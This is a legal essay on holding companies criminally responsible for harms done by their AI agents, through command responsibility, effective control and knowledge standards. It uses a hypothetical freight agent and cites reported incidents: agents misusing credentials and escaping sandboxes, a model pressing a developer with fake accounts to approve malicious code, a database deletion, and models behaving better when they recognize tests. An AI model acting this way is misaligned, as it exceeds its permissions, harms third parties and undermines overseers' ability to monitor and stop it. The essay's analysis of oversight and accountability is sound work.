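Crootof's *War Torts* considers cases in which a weapon does something that looks like a war crime although no human acted intentionally or recklessly. She thinks nobody can or should be criminally liable in these cases, and that command responsibility cannot change this because it was never meant to be a fully independent source of liability. She separates them from what she calls the easy cases, such as a programmer who designs a weapon to commit war crimes or a commander who recklessly sends a weapon that cannot tell civilians from soldiers into a city.

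Crootof would instead hold states liable for the "war torts" that their weapons commit. *War Torts* favors tort law, the civil law of compensation for injuries, because it is designed for unintended wrongs, whereas criminal law focuses on guilty individuals. A 2022 article by Crootof, also called *War Torts*, extends the complaint to ordinary warfare, where no entity is liable for lawful but unintended harm, however many civilians suffer it.

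In commerce, the company takes the place of the state, since it also has money and decides what to deploy. The gap is narrower there because a firm that loses its bookings can already sue the company that ran the agent, although it may not win. Crootof's argument is therefore a reason to ask whether a criminal rule for deployers is needed when the harm was a genuine accident. The argument is weaker when the company ignored repeated warnings, because the company has then done something blameworthy itself.

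### Three ways to repair the rule

A legislature that wants command responsibility for AI agents has to replace or remove the requirement of an underlying offence. It could create a legal fiction that treats an agent as a subordinate and allows a court to attribute a state of mind to it. *Operational Agency* (2026) proposes a similar fiction for tracing culpability through AI systems. The paper starts from the premise that an agent's independence hides the human choices behind its acts.

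Under such a fiction, a court would have to decide what the agent intended, mainly from its transcript, which is an imperfect guide. Some results would be odd. A person who concluded, as the model did in Anthropic's malicious-software incident, that everything was a simulation might have a good defence of mistake. If the agent had the same defence, there would be no underlying offence, and Anthropic would not be liable under this rule even if it had supervised the agent poorly.

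A conduct-only rule would avoid that inquiry. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) observes that agents can engage in conduct that would be a civil or criminal wrong if a human did it. If limited to crimes, that description could serve as the underlying offence, which is roughly what Buchan and Tsagourias already want. But many crimes are ordinary acts done with a bad intention. Moving money out of an account is theft only if the person is dishonest, so the statute has to specify what the hypothetical human knew. It could assume that the human knew everything in the agent's instructions and transcript, and make the test whether a reasonable person with that knowledge would have realized that the act was forbidden. This test would cover some honest mistakes but miss harms like the PocketOS deletion, because an employee who wiped a database by accident would not usually be guilty of a crime.

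The third possibility is to drop the underlying offence and require only harm of a specified kind, perhaps through a new corporate offence. This would cover the lost database. Scharf and Bazzy note that strict liability meets resistance for serious international crimes, where courts have traditionally considered a moral element essential. Requiring only harm would not create strict liability if the prosecutor still had to prove control, knowledge and a failure to act, but the whole moral case for conviction would then rest on those elements. "Harm" is also too broad, since businesses lawfully cost one another money every day.

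The table applies the three options to the freight case and some variations on it. A "yes" means only that the court can go on to consider control, knowledge and prevention.

| What happened | Legal fiction | Conduct only | Harm only |
|---|---|---|---|
| The transcript shows the agent identifying the credential as another firm's. That firm loses $600,000. | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The transcript shows the agent treating the bookings as the freight company's own duplicates. The loss is the same. | Probably not | Depends on what the imaginary human knew | Yes |
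| The agent identifies the credential as another firm's and cancels the bookings, but the port restores them before anyone loses money. | Yes | Yes | No |
| The agent lawfully books the last berths, and the other firm loses $600,000. | No | No | Yes, unless the statute requires a wrongful act |

The original facts fit either of the first two rows, depending on a transcript the company holds. Under the legal fiction, the wording of that transcript could decide whether the case continues. Under the conduct-only rule, the company's access records would matter more. The last row shows why a harm-only rule needs the word "wrongful", which brings back part of the conduct requirement.

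For serious harms, the conduct-only rule is probably the best of these options. It keeps the link to crime that gives command responsibility its purpose, and it doesn't require a court to find that software had a guilty mind. A legislature could also treat the agent's conduct as the company's own, but then the company would be the offender, and the law would not have to treat the agent as a subordinate.

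### Treating the agent as a tool

Many lawyers would avoid this question by treating the agent as a tool. Schmitt's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2013), a reply to critics of autonomous weapons, opens with the old saying "A sword is never a killer". On this view, the person who uses an agent to commit a crime is the criminal.

This works well when the user has a criminal purpose. A manager who tells an agent to break into a rival's booking account is directly liable, even if the agent chooses the method. Criminal law already has a similar principle for human helpers, called innocent agency. Someone with a guilty mind who uses an innocent helper to commit a crime, such as by tricking a courier into delivering stolen goods, can still be convicted. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) discusses this principle in relation to people hired by AI agents through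 online platforms, who may not know that their task is part of a crime.

The tool view fails when no person has acted wrongfully. In an example from *Operational Agency*, a user lawfully asks an agent for a report on market trends, and the agent creates further agents that copy huge amounts of copyrighted material. Coco reports that some scholars use the term "hard AI crime" for harm that nobody can trace to a person's wrongful act. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) notes that we typically hold a machine's operator responsible, or sometimes its manufacturer if the machine departs from its specification, but an autonomous system may have no human operator.

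The freight case has the same problem if the company only asked its agent to arrange shipments. Nobody at the company intended to cancel another firm's bookings, so an offence that requires intent would not apply. Recklessness might be enough for some national offences if a manager knew that agents had used unauthorized credentials in testing and deployed them anyway. The Rome Statute is stricter. It normally requires intent and knowledge, which judges at the International Criminal Court have interpreted as virtual certainty about the consequences. Krook proposes closing the gap by changing the law to make users strictly liable where the risk is common knowledge.

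Spadaro prefers to keep a human in enough control of the machine to be directly responsible, so that the person's superior can be liable in turn. This does not help with a first, unexpected malfunction, when the operator may have no guilty mind either. After that, Spadaro argues, both the operator and the superior are on notice, and the superior may have to withdraw the system until it is fixed. In the freight case, nobody might be criminally liable for the first cancellation. If an employee then ran the unchanged agent again, knowing that it would cancel more bookings, the employee could be guilty of a crime, and a manager who knowingly allowed it could be liable for a human subordinate's crime.

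## Testing for effective control

If a legislature adopts the conduct-only rule, what the freight company's agent did can count as the underlying offence, but a court must still decide whether the company had effective control over the agent. Paying for the agent and writing its instructions make control likely but don't prove it. International judges have declined to treat some people who gave orders to perpetrators as their superiors, and have rejected the argument that a commander controls any force he chooses to use.

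### How the tribunals recognize control

A court would probably start from the definition of effective control that the trial judges in Bemba's case set out in 2016. ICRC's *Trial Judgment in the Case of the Prosecutor V. Jean-Pierre Bemba Gombo* reproduces it. The judges accepted the ability to prevent or punish crimes, or to refer them to the authorities, but not mere influence over the troops, however substantial. Appeal judges acquitted Bemba in 2018, but mainly on other grounds.

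Prosecutors in the Čelebići appeal argued that substantial influence should suffice for command responsibility, but the judges found too little support for this in state practice, according to IRMCT's *Effective control v. substantial influence*. Even great influence can fall short, as in the trial of Dario Kordić, a Bosnian Croat politician. Case Matrix Network, which compiles international criminal law, quotes the judges' finding that Kordić had enormous power in central Bosnia and at times issued orders to soldiers. They still concluded that he was not their superior.

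Much of the best evidence of effective control concerns what happened after a superior gave an order. Grégoire Ndahimana, a mayor in Rwanda during the 1994 genocide, sent communal policemen to guard a convent and a health centre, told one to escort a Tutsi refugee to safety, and later demoted a brigadier. IRMCT's *Indicators of effective control* reports that the police obeyed him and that judges relied on this to find that he controlled them. So even humane orders can help to prove control. A single obeyed order proves less, and when soldiers carried out killings on the orders of Ephrem Setako, a Rwandan lieutenant colonel, appeal judges held that this was not sufficient to show effective control. Ordering a crime is a separate basis of liability.

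Disobedience suggests a lack of effective control. In Orić's case, the judges considered the erratic behaviour of one military policeman when deciding whether Orić had been able to control him. An AI agent that follows its instructions only some of the time raises a similar doubt about whether its deployer can control it.

The ruling most relevant to deployers concerns Enver Hadžihasanović, who commanded the 3rd Corps of the Bosnian army. A detachment of Muslim volunteers, El Mujahedin, fought alongside the corps and committed crimes. The trial judges reasoned that the corps had not been forced to use the detachment and had benefited from it, so its commanders had accepted the consequences. The appeal judges thought that the benefit might create some other form of responsibility, but that it did not show an ability to prevent or punish the crimes. They also refused to infer that the corps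 controlled the detachment from the fact that nobody else had authority over it.

On that reasoning, a prosecutor cannot prove that the freight company controlled its agent by showing that the company profited from the agent and that nobody else was in charge. The legal scholar Mihailis Diamantis has proposed a test that combines control with benefit, under which the company's profit would count for more.

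The superior's power must also come from seniority in some formal or informal hierarchy. IRMCT's *Superior-subordinate relationship* gives the example of a police officer, who may be able to stop and punish crimes in a district but is not the superior of everyone living there. Civilians can be superiors if they have the same degree of control as a military commander, even if they exercise it differently. A company therefore needs a comparable ability to enforce its decisions, but not ranks or a disciplinary code.

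### The other "effective control" test

The law of state responsibility also has a test called "effective control", and a drafter who copied it by mistake would produce a very different rule. In 1986 the International Court of Justice considered whether the United States was responsible for abuses by the contras, rebels it had funded, armed and trained to fight Nicaragua's government. The court held that the United States would be responsible for the abuses only if it had effective control of the operations in which they occurred. Financing the contras and helping to select their targets did not meet that standard.

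The Nicaragua test determines whether a group's act counts as the state's own. Under command responsibility, the act remains someone else's, and effective control means that a superior could have prevented or punished it. The Nicaragua test is stricter because it requires control of the particular operation, whereas a general can have effective control over a soldier without taking part in the soldier's crime. A deployer that sets a goal and leaves the steps to its agent would rarely meet the Nicaragua test, even though that arrangement is the main reason for considering command responsibility.

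The judges in Bemba's case also applied a looser test, called overall control, to decide whether the war was international, not whether Bemba controlled his own forces. The test is met when a state helps organize, coordinate or plan an armed group's military actions, in addition to financing, training or equipping the group. Chad had given the rebels some troops and weapons, but the judges saw no evidence that it had helped plan their actions.

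### Whether autonomy rules out control

Some writers think effective control over an autonomous weapon is impossible because nobody approves each attack. If so, the weapon's commander would not be liable under command responsibility. Crootof raised this concern in 2016, observing that it was unclear what effective control over such a weapon would consist of.

A 2023 article in the journal *Criminal Law and Philosophy* examined this objection against the tribunals' decisions on control. One difficulty for the objection is that armies have little use for a weapon with no limits on where and what it attacks. A commander who sets those limits, or decides when to launch, has some ability to prevent crimes even without approving each shot. States must also review new weapons before using them in war, which requires some ability to predict their effects. *Command Responsibility in Military AI Contexts*,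 a 2024 follow-up, concludes that the doctrine is sound in theory and that its significant practical problems do not alone rule it out.

The tribunals never took effective control to mean control of every act. That standard makes sense for commercial agents too, since a deployer that had to approve every step would hardly be using an agent. But the court has to look at the powers the company actually had, because a company doesn't necessarily control an agent that someone could in principle have restricted.

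### Five powers that a court can check

The first power to check is power over the agent's access. An agent cannot cancel bookings in a system it cannot log into, so a claimant should find out who issued its credentials, who connected it to the network and who could have revoked both. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, point out that limits the deploying organization writes alone may fix what an agent can reach without settling what authority it acts under. Reach is what matters for control, and the freight company could have removed the stored credential whether or not anyone had authorized the agent to use it.

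The next things to examine are the agent's instructions and whether the agent follows them when they change. Judges in the case of Tihomir Blaškić, a Bosnian Croat commander, held that issuing humanitarian orders did not by itself establish control over the troops who received them. An instruction telling an agent to obey the law is similarly weak evidence of control. A log showing that the agent's behaviour changed the day after the company changed an instruction is much stronger evidence.

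Somebody must also be able to see what the agent is doing. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), OpenAI had closely monitored only its "highest risk workloads" before the Hugging Face attack, and its employees did not know about the agents' message board. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, called close tracking of agent logs elementary. A company that can halt all its agents can halt one that nobody is watching, so poor visibility doesn't necessarily remove control, but it makes anyone less likely to use that control in time.

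The ability to halt an agent is the closest equivalent to a commander's power to withdraw troops. Just Security, a law and policy publication, warns that interfaces with limited override functions can make human intervention "more symbolic than substantive". *Deviant Machines* notes a parallel in criminology, where a guardian's effect depends on capability, not presence. A court should therefore ask for the results of a shutdown drill rather than evidence that someone was watching a dashboard.

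Finally, someone may be able to alter the model by retraining it or replacing it with another version. This power is the closest equivalent to disciplining an agent, and most deployers lack it. The table shows how powers are usually divided between the developer and the deployer when the deployer pays to use a model on the developer's servers, and when the deployer runs its own copy.

| Power | Deployer | Developer, if it hosts the model | Developer, if the deployer runs its own copy |
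|---|---|---|---|
| Limit what the agent can touch | Strong: grants and revokes credentials and tools | Weak: can forbid some uses but seldom sees the deployer's systems | None |
| Change its instructions | Strong: writes the task and the standing instructions | Moderate: trains the model to follow certain rules | None after release |
| See its actions | Strong, if it keeps logs | Partial: sees requests and replies, subject to the contract | None |
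| Halt it | Strong, if it built a way to do so | Strong but blunt: can refuse requests or close the account | None |
| Alter the model | Weak with a hosted model, though it can switch to another; strong with its own copy | Strong | Can publish a new version but not impose it |

Depending on the contract and software, a platform or system provider may hold some of these powers instead. In the freight case, the company probably held all but the last. That should be enough, because effective control requires the ability to prevent the conduct, not every means of preventing it. A developer that tests its own agents, as OpenAI did in July, holds all five powers, at least formally.

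### How quickly someone can stop the agent

Halting an agent prevents only the actions it has not yet taken. The number of actions it completes before it stops is the delay divided by the time per action. If an agent takes one action every two seconds and a person needs ten minutes to respond, the agent completes 300 actions in that time.

In November 2026 OpenAI announced a central system for stopping its research jobs. OpenAI's *Control Room* reports that model output ends within 35 seconds of a decision to halt a job. An agent working at the same rate could take about 17 actions in that time, and all 400 of the freight company's agents together could take about 6,800.

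| Delay before the halt | Actions by one agent | Actions by 400 agents |
|---|---|---|
| 35 seconds | About 17 | 7,000 |
| 10 minutes | 300 | 120,000 |
| 2.5 hours | 4,500 | 1,800,000 |

Suppose the other firm's $600,000 loss came from one agent cancelling 300 bookings worth $2,000 each, one every two seconds. A halt order given at the first cancellation and taking effect 35 seconds later would have limited the loss to roughly $35,000.

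But the 35 seconds begin only when a person or monitoring program decides to stop the job. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026) explains that the system refuses the job's next request for model output, and that a temporary store of earlier permissions causes the delay. Presumably a command the agent has already sent to another computer can keep running. The system covers OpenAI's research, while OpenAI's public services have separate shutdown arrangements, so a business using an OpenAI model cannot assume that the 35-second figure applies to its agents.

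TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that during an incident on 20 September, OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until somebody stopped it manually. At our assumed rate, an agent could take 4,500 actions during that final delay alone.

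If a 35-second halt had followed the acknowledgement, the agent could have taken about 557 actions in all, only about 17 of them after the order. Faster detection would therefore have helped more than a faster halt. According to 卜 in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, OpenAI's guidelines, published eight days later, call for training to pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time. That rule might not have helped here, since somebody acknowledged the alert within three minutes.

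A company may still have had control in the legal sense even if its off switch was slow or broken. OpenAI did eventually stop the run, so it could have prevented any further acts by the agent. Control is harder to establish over acts that the agent completed before anyone could have responded. The coding agent at PocketOS deleted the database in nine seconds, which is time for about four actions. No human supervisor could have intervened, but PocketOS may have been able to keep the key out of the agent's reach beforehand. A court that measured control only by how quickly a company could stop an agent would overlook that possibility. Whether a company should have set such limits is a question about the adequacy of its measures.

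### Agents that direct other agents

An agent can divide a job among other agents, including ones it created. The judges in Bemba's case said it did not matter whether there were intermediaries between a commander and the perpetrators, as long as the commander had effective control over the perpetrators. They also required no minimum number of subordinates. A deployer therefore does not lose control merely because its agent passed a task to a second agent, which passed it to a third.

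Effective control depends on whether the deployer's powers reach the whole chain of agents. If every agent depends on the same credentials and the same model service, revoking either stops them all. OpenAI designed Control Room to connect every research job that uses its models, so a halt should also apply to an agent created by another agent. It might not apply to an agent that obtains its own account with another supplier. Signs of lost control would include agents that keep working after the deployer has stopped the agent that created them, or that follow another agent's instructions over the deployer's.

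Replication also increases the number of actions taken during a delay. In a hypothetical case, one agent and each agent it creates produce another every minute, and each acts every two seconds. One agent takes 30 actions in the first minute, two take 60 in the second, and the number keeps doubling each minute. After ten minutes the total is 30 × (1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512), or 30,690 actions, compared with 300 without replication. A halt that took 35 seconds would still allow only about 17 actions, because the first agent would not yet have produced another.

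Blycha and colleagues ask what the law should do when agents deployed by different organizations cooperate towards a shared goal by unlawful means. Suppose the freight company's agent asks an agent run by the port to cancel the bookings, and the port's agent does so. The El Mujahedin ruling suggests that the freight company would not be the superior of the port's agent, because even frequent cooperation is not control. The company would still control its own agent and could be held responsible for that agent's request.

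Kolt offers a broader reason to doubt that supervision will work. Drawing on the economics of delegation, Kolt argues that the usual remedies of incentives, monitoring and enforcement may fail with agents that make uninterpretable decisions at unprecedented speed and scale. In Kolt's example, a user tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail platform. It is unclear whether the agent may hand work to others, how often it should ask for consent, or how the user could intervene.

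This argument is strong against a company that relies on people reading logs. An agent that acts every two seconds takes 14,400 actions in an eight-hour shift, far more than one employee could examine properly. Monitoring software can keep up, though it may miss misconduct that looks like ordinary work. The argument is weaker against a company that uses automatic halts or limits access, for example by withholding the password to a booking system, because neither measure requires anyone to understand why the agent acted. Kolt's concern therefore seems to be more about what a deployer can know than about whether it has control.

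### Too little control, or only the appearance of it

Critics who fear an accountability gap say that so many parties share control that none has enough to be held responsible. *Countering the Humans vs AWS Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025) argues that mistakes by autonomous weapons are likely to arise from a series of linked errors by humans and machines that share control. The same could be true of a commercial agent whose model, tools and instructions come from different companies.

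The tribunals have partly answered this by holding that several superiors can each have effective control over the same subordinate. Ildéphonse Nizeyimana, a Rwandan army officer, tried to show that another officer, Muvunyi, had the power to prevent the crimes or punish the perpetrators. The appeal judges replied that proof of Muvunyi's authority did not cast doubt on Nizeyimana's. In the same way, the freight company could not escape responsibility by showing that the developer might have closed the company's account.

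This answer works only if at least one party could have stopped the agent, because a court cannot combine two companies' inadequate powers to hold both liable. But cases in which neither company has enough power may be rarer than the critics suggest. If one company can see what the agent is doing and another can halt it, the second has effective control, and the missing element is knowledge. Effective control is absent only when nobody can stop the agent, such as when it runs a copied model on computers it has rented.

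The developer's position is less certain. Its power to cut off a customer somewhat resembles the police officer's power over a district, which does not create a superior-subordinate relationship. But developers commonly train models to put the developer's rules ahead of the customer's, which resembles seniority in a chain of command. A statute should say whether a developer that only hosts a model counts as a superior, because the existing cases support either answer.

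Critics who fear overreach worry instead that courts will mistake formal authority for real power. Suppose the freight company appoints a director of AI agents who cannot revoke a credential without the engineering department's approval. The title would count against the director, because tribunals treat formal authority as a reasonable basis for assuming control. However, IRMCT's *Superior responsibility* states that the prosecutor must still prove effective control beyond reasonable doubt. This requirement has practical effect. In the Čelebići trial, ICTY judges acquitted Zejnil Delalić even though prosecutors alleged that he had coordinated forces in the area.

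A company that deploys an agent without any means of stopping it has chosen to do so. In reply to the overreach criticism, it seems odd to excuse the company because the agent then proved unstoppable. The philosopher Himmelreich similarly bases a commander's responsibility on control, but limits the claim to commanders who have a real choice, where deploying the weapon risks harm and not deploying it does not. A company usually has such a choice, though an employee whose head office insists on using agents may not.

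This reply resembles the reasoning that the appeal judges rejected in Hadžihasanović's case. Choosing to use a force does not prove an ability to control it afterwards. If it did, every deployer would have effective control from launch, and a court would never need to test for it. The choice is better evidence that the company was at fault in deploying the agent. A legislature that wants to punish that fault should create a separate duty to keep a working way to halt any agent that could cause serious harm.

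### Giving control away

Without a duty to keep control of its agents, a deployer could reduce its liability by reducing its control. It might let a contractor hold the only off switch, give an agent administrative powers that employees cannot revoke, or never build a way to stop it. The company could then benefit from a rule that IRMCT reports from the appeal of Vujadin Popović and others, that a superior who could not do what was needed to prevent or punish crimes did not have effective control.

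Existing law blocks some of these manoeuvres. If the contractor must follow the company's orders, the company still has control through an intermediary. The Bemba judges also counted the power to replace people and reorganize units as evidence of control, so a company that can take back the switch at any time has not really given it up. But a company that never had a switch, and could not have obtained one after launch, would have a much better defence.

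A statute could remove that advantage by treating a deployer as having any power it could reasonably have kept or set up. The word "reasonably" protects smaller businesses. A startup that buys a coding agent probably cannot redesign the agent's shutdown system, though it can decide where to store its own keys. The rule should also spare a deployer that built a working switch if an intruder disabled it. That company would be closer to Yamashita as Murphy saw him, a commander whose enemy had destroyed his means of control.

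## Testing what the organization knew or should have known

Two of the freight company's 5,000 test tasks involved unauthorized credentials, so it had some warning before its agent cancelled the other firm's bookings. Even if the company had effective control over that agent, a court applying command responsibility must still decide whether the company knew enough. Depending on the standard, two odd test results might be more than enough or far too few.

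### Four standards of knowledge

Actual knowledge is the standard most favourable to a superior. The prosecutor has to prove that the superior was aware of the crimes before, during or after them, but can rely on circumstantial evidence, including rank. The Bosnian Croat commander Tihomir Blaškić complained on appeal that his trial judges had inferred his knowledge from his position. The appeal judges disagreed in *Prosecutor v. Tihomir Blaskic* (ICTY, 2004), because the trial judges had treated his position as only one sign of knowledge. A prosecutor could likewise use a manager's job to suggest that the manager had read a test report, but would want other evidence too, such as an email discussing the report.

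The International Criminal Court's alternative standard for civilian superiors is conscious disregard, which covers an executive who reads a clear warning and carries on. The freight company would argue that two results in 5,000 were not a clear warning.

The tribunals for Yugoslavia and Rwanda used the broader test of whether the superior "had reason to know". General information that puts the superior on notice is enough. IRMCT's *Had reason to know standard* gives the Čelebići appeal judges' example of a commander who hears that some of his soldiers are violent or unstable, or have been drinking before a mission. The commander need not have read the information if it was available to him. Ferdinand Nahimana, a civilian who helped found the Rwandan radio station RTLM, argued that he was liable only if he had direct personal knowledge of what its journalists were saying. The judges in his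 case held that he had at least reason to know of a significant risk that they would incite serious crimes against Tutsi.

The International Criminal Court's standard for military commanders, "should have known", is the harshest. Pre-trial judges in Bemba's case decided in 2009 that it covers a commander who negligently failed to find out. A commander can therefore be liable even if they received no warning, which partly returns the law to the charge against Yamashita.

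| Standard | Who is subject to it | What the prosecutor must show | Does the freight company meet it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual knowledge | All superiors | Awareness of the crimes | Only if someone knew what the live agents were doing |
| Conscious disregard | Civilian superiors at the International Criminal Court | The superior had clear information and ignored it | Arguably, if managers read the test report |
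| Had reason to know | All superiors at the Yugoslavia and Rwanda tribunals | Alarming information was available, read or unread | Probably |
| Should have known | Military commanders at the International Criminal Court | A competent superior would have found out | Yes, and perhaps even if it had run no tests |

### What the Blaškić appeal decided about risk

Blaškić's trial judges sentenced him to 45 years in prison, mainly for ordering attacks in which his troops committed crimes against Bosnian Muslim civilians. They reasoned that a person who gives an order knowing and accepting the risk that crimes will result is guilty of ordering those crimes. The appeal judges rejected this in 2004. "The knowledge of any kind of risk, however low, does not suffice," they wrote, because violations are always possible, so the trial judges' standard would make every commander who issued an order guilty.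 They required that the commander be aware of a substantial likelihood that someone would commit a crime in carrying out the order.

The judges had looked at how national courts deal with risk. In the United States, the Model Penal Code defines recklessness as consciously disregarding a "substantial and unjustifiable" risk. Australia's High Court held in *R v. Crabbe* that someone who kills without intending serious harm is guilty of murder only if he knew that death or serious injury was probable, not just possible.

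Apart from their ruling on ordering, the same judges dealt with a mistake about command responsibility. The trial judges had held that a commander who is ignorant through his own negligence "had reason to know", and even the prosecutors conceded that this went too far. The appeal judges held that a superior is liable only if information was available that would have put him on notice, and that failing to acquire such information is not an offence in itself.

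*Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems*, by Malik and colleagues, conflates these two rulings. It argues that knowing what an autonomous system *could* do does not give a commander reason to know what it did, and quotes the "however low" sentence in support. But that sentence comes from the ruling on ordering, as International Crimes Database's *The Prosecutor v. Tihomir Blaškić* also shows. Malik and colleagues do accept that "should have known" is broader and leaves the argument open at the International Criminal Court.

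Pavle Strugar, a Yugoslav general, ordered an attack on Srđ, a hill above Dubrovnik, in December 1991, and his forces unlawfully shelled the city's Old Town. His trial judges found that before the attack he knew of a real risk of such shelling, but not of a substantial likelihood, and so did not yet have reason to know. In its appeal judgment, ICTY (2008) called that an error of law. A superior meets the knowledge requirement for command responsibility if he has information about a risk that is alarming enough to justify further inquiry.

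Strugar knew that troops had shelled the Old Town without authorization in October and November, that a unit probably involved in November was taking part again under the same commander, and that earlier orders against shelling had not worked. He also knew that nobody had faced consequences. The appeal judges faulted him for not finding out whether his subordinates understood those orders and were inclined to obey them.

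A narrower version of the argument by Malik and colleagues still holds. Every soldier with a rifle could shoot a prisoner, but no tribunal has treated that ability as notice. The examples in the Čelebići appeal, such as drinking and violent character, concern what particular soldiers were likely to do. A manual stating that an agent can read stored passwords describes a capability, whereas two test tasks in which agents used such passwords are evidence of a tendency. The freight company had evidence of a tendency, so the argument does not help it much.

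Case Matrix Network quotes the tribunals' distinction between information about the general situation and information that a superior's own subordinates might commit crimes. This distinction would help a company that had only read the news. Press reports about OpenAI's agents breaking into Hugging Face are mostly general information for a company that uses another model to book freight, but they come closer to information about its own agents for a company that runs the same model with the same safeguards switched off.

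### Knowing the rate without knowing the instance

Commanders rarely have statistics on how often their soldiers will commit crimes, but companies can have such statistics on their agents. Two events in 5,000 tasks is a rate of 0.04%, which implies 8 events a day at 20,000 tasks a day.

This estimate is rough because it comes from only two events. If the events are independent and the test tasks resemble the live ones, the 95% interval is about 0.24 to 7.2 events per 5,000 tasks. The company's agents handle four times that many tasks in a day, so the daily interval is roughly 1 to 29 events. Using the estimated rate, the company could have worked out the following on the morning it launched.

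| Event on the first day | Probability |
|---|---|
| At least one of the 400 agents uses a credential nobody gave it | 99.97% |
| A particular agent does so, in its 50 tasks | About 2% |
| A particular task involves it | 0.04% |

Even at the low end of the interval, the chance of at least one event in a week is 99.9%. The company could therefore be almost certain that its agents would do this sort of thing, yet have no idea which agent would do it, when, or to whom. Did it know about the act that cost the other firm $600,000?

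One reason to say yes is that the law does not usually require knowledge of the details. A man who puts one poisoned bottle among 20,000 on supermarket shelves can hardly defend himself by saying that he didn't know who would drink it. The prosecutors in Strugar argued similarly that a duty to prevent crimes would mean very little if it applied only when a superior was certain the crimes would happen.

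A supermarket chain with 100,000 employees can be practically certain that some of them will steal from customers this year. Nobody would say that its directors knew about each theft, and convicting them for opening the shops would clearly be overreach. But the directors are as sure of what will happen as the poisoner is. Unlike the poisoner, they have a good reason for running the business and can take sensible precautions against theft. That is a reason to distinguish the two cases when judging the measures they took, and to count a known rate of harm as notice in both.

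Knowing how often an agent misbehaves, however, should not count as actual knowledge that it has misbehaved in a particular case. The tribunals have made the same distinction about knowledge of past crimes. Milorad Krnojelac, who ran a prison in Bosnia, saw a guard beat a detainee after a failed escape. The appeal judges held that this did not prove he knew of other acts of torture, but that it could give him reason to know of them. They reached a similar result for Amir Kubura, a Bosnian army officer who knew that his men had plundered one area before they plundered another. A company that sees an agent inside another firm's booking system and leaves it running is more blameworthy than one that knows only how often its agents do such things, so the law should keep actual knowledge as a separate category.

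Near-certainty also depends on volume. A business that runs one of these agents would expect only one event every 50 days, although its agent is as unreliable as the freight company's. A statute that made near-certainty the test would cover large deployers but not small ones that took the same risk on every task. A better test is whether the rate was alarming for that type of act, given the harm it could do.

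The type of offence also has to be defined carefully. In Krnojelac's case, the appeal judges held that knowing about beatings is not enough for torture. The superior must also have some information that the beatings served one of the purposes that make them torture. Other rulings that IRMCT cites require reason to know of the facts that make the conduct criminal. For the freight company, those facts include the agent's lack of permission, which the test results showed, but do not obviously include damage to another firm's bookings. The company therefore had notice of unauthorized access, but to establish notice of sabotage of another firm's data, the prosecutor needs more evidence, such as a test in which an agent altered another firm's records.

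Credential events can be much more frequent than the harm they cause. If one in a hundred of them harms another firm, the expected number of harmful events is 0.08 a day, or about one every 12 or 13 days. The company could still predict this, but only if somebody had estimated what share of credential events harm other firms.

Scharf and Bazzy would hold people liable as accessories if they knowingly rely on AI systems in ways that make unlawful outcomes more likely. This form of liability is well suited to rates, but "more likely" needs a comparison. Any agent makes misuse of credentials more likely than having no agent, but a tired clerk with access to many passwords might be worse than the agent.

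A company that keeps logs won't be ignorant of specific instances for long. After ten days the freight company would have records of about 80 events. If the costly cancellation happened on the eleventh day, the company would already have had these dated examples as well as a percentage, whether or not anybody had looked at them.

### What test results tell a deployer

Many deployers rely on tests run by the developer or a government body. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports Anthropic's November figures for one such test, in which Anthropic placed models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment for running software. Claude Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 39% for Mythos 5.

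A deployer cannot assume that such a percentage applies to its own work. If the freight company's agents misused credentials in 3.1% of live tasks, the company would see 620 events a day instead of 8. The sandbox test gave the model an unusual opportunity to misbehave that booking freight may seldom offer. The published figure is good evidence that the model sometimes misuses credentials, and it gives the deployer reason to run its own tests to find the rate.

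The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) got a more dramatic result in the test of Mythos 5 that affected real people. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took actions beyond the intended scope of the exercise in 9 of 43 runs, or about one in five. In one incident, it used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). The test was a hacking exercise with the usual cyber safeguards switched off, so the result would put another organization on notice if it planned a similar exercise, but much less so if it wanted the model to draft invoices.

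Good results are harder to interpret because models may recognize a test and behave better in it than they would at work. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 usually suspected it was in an alignment evaluation during pre-release tests. According to XenoSpectrum, AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether newer models did better than Mythos 5 because of improved training or because they were aware of being evaluated. The drop from 39% to 3.1% in the sandbox test is open to the same doubt. A deployer that relied on that drop without asking whether the model had recognized the test was not necessarily careless, but the result was less reassuring than it looks.

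A company might also excuse a bad test result by saying that its agent attacked a fake server only because it thought the server was fake. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) give good reason to doubt this excuse in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. They recreated AISI's exercise in simulation and found that Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for concluding that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other developers and recommend treating bad behaviour in tests as important evidence even if the model thought nothing was real. A court deciding whether a company had notice should treat such behaviour the same way.

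Measured rates can also be too low if testers miss some of the misconduct. AISI describes its counts of cheating as lower bounds because its monitor may miss some cases. If the freight company's testers caught only half of the events, the corrected estimate would be 16 a day. Finding no events in 5,000 tasks would not have ruled out a rate of about 3 in 5,000, or 12 events a day, at the usual 95% confidence level.

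Outside reviewers sometimes see more than deployers can. METR's *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026) agreed with Anthropic, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low as of July, mainly because of the models' limited capabilities rather than Anthropic's safeguards or training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than outsiders could tell. A court should not treat a deployer that read only the public version as if it had that information, at least before METR's review came out.

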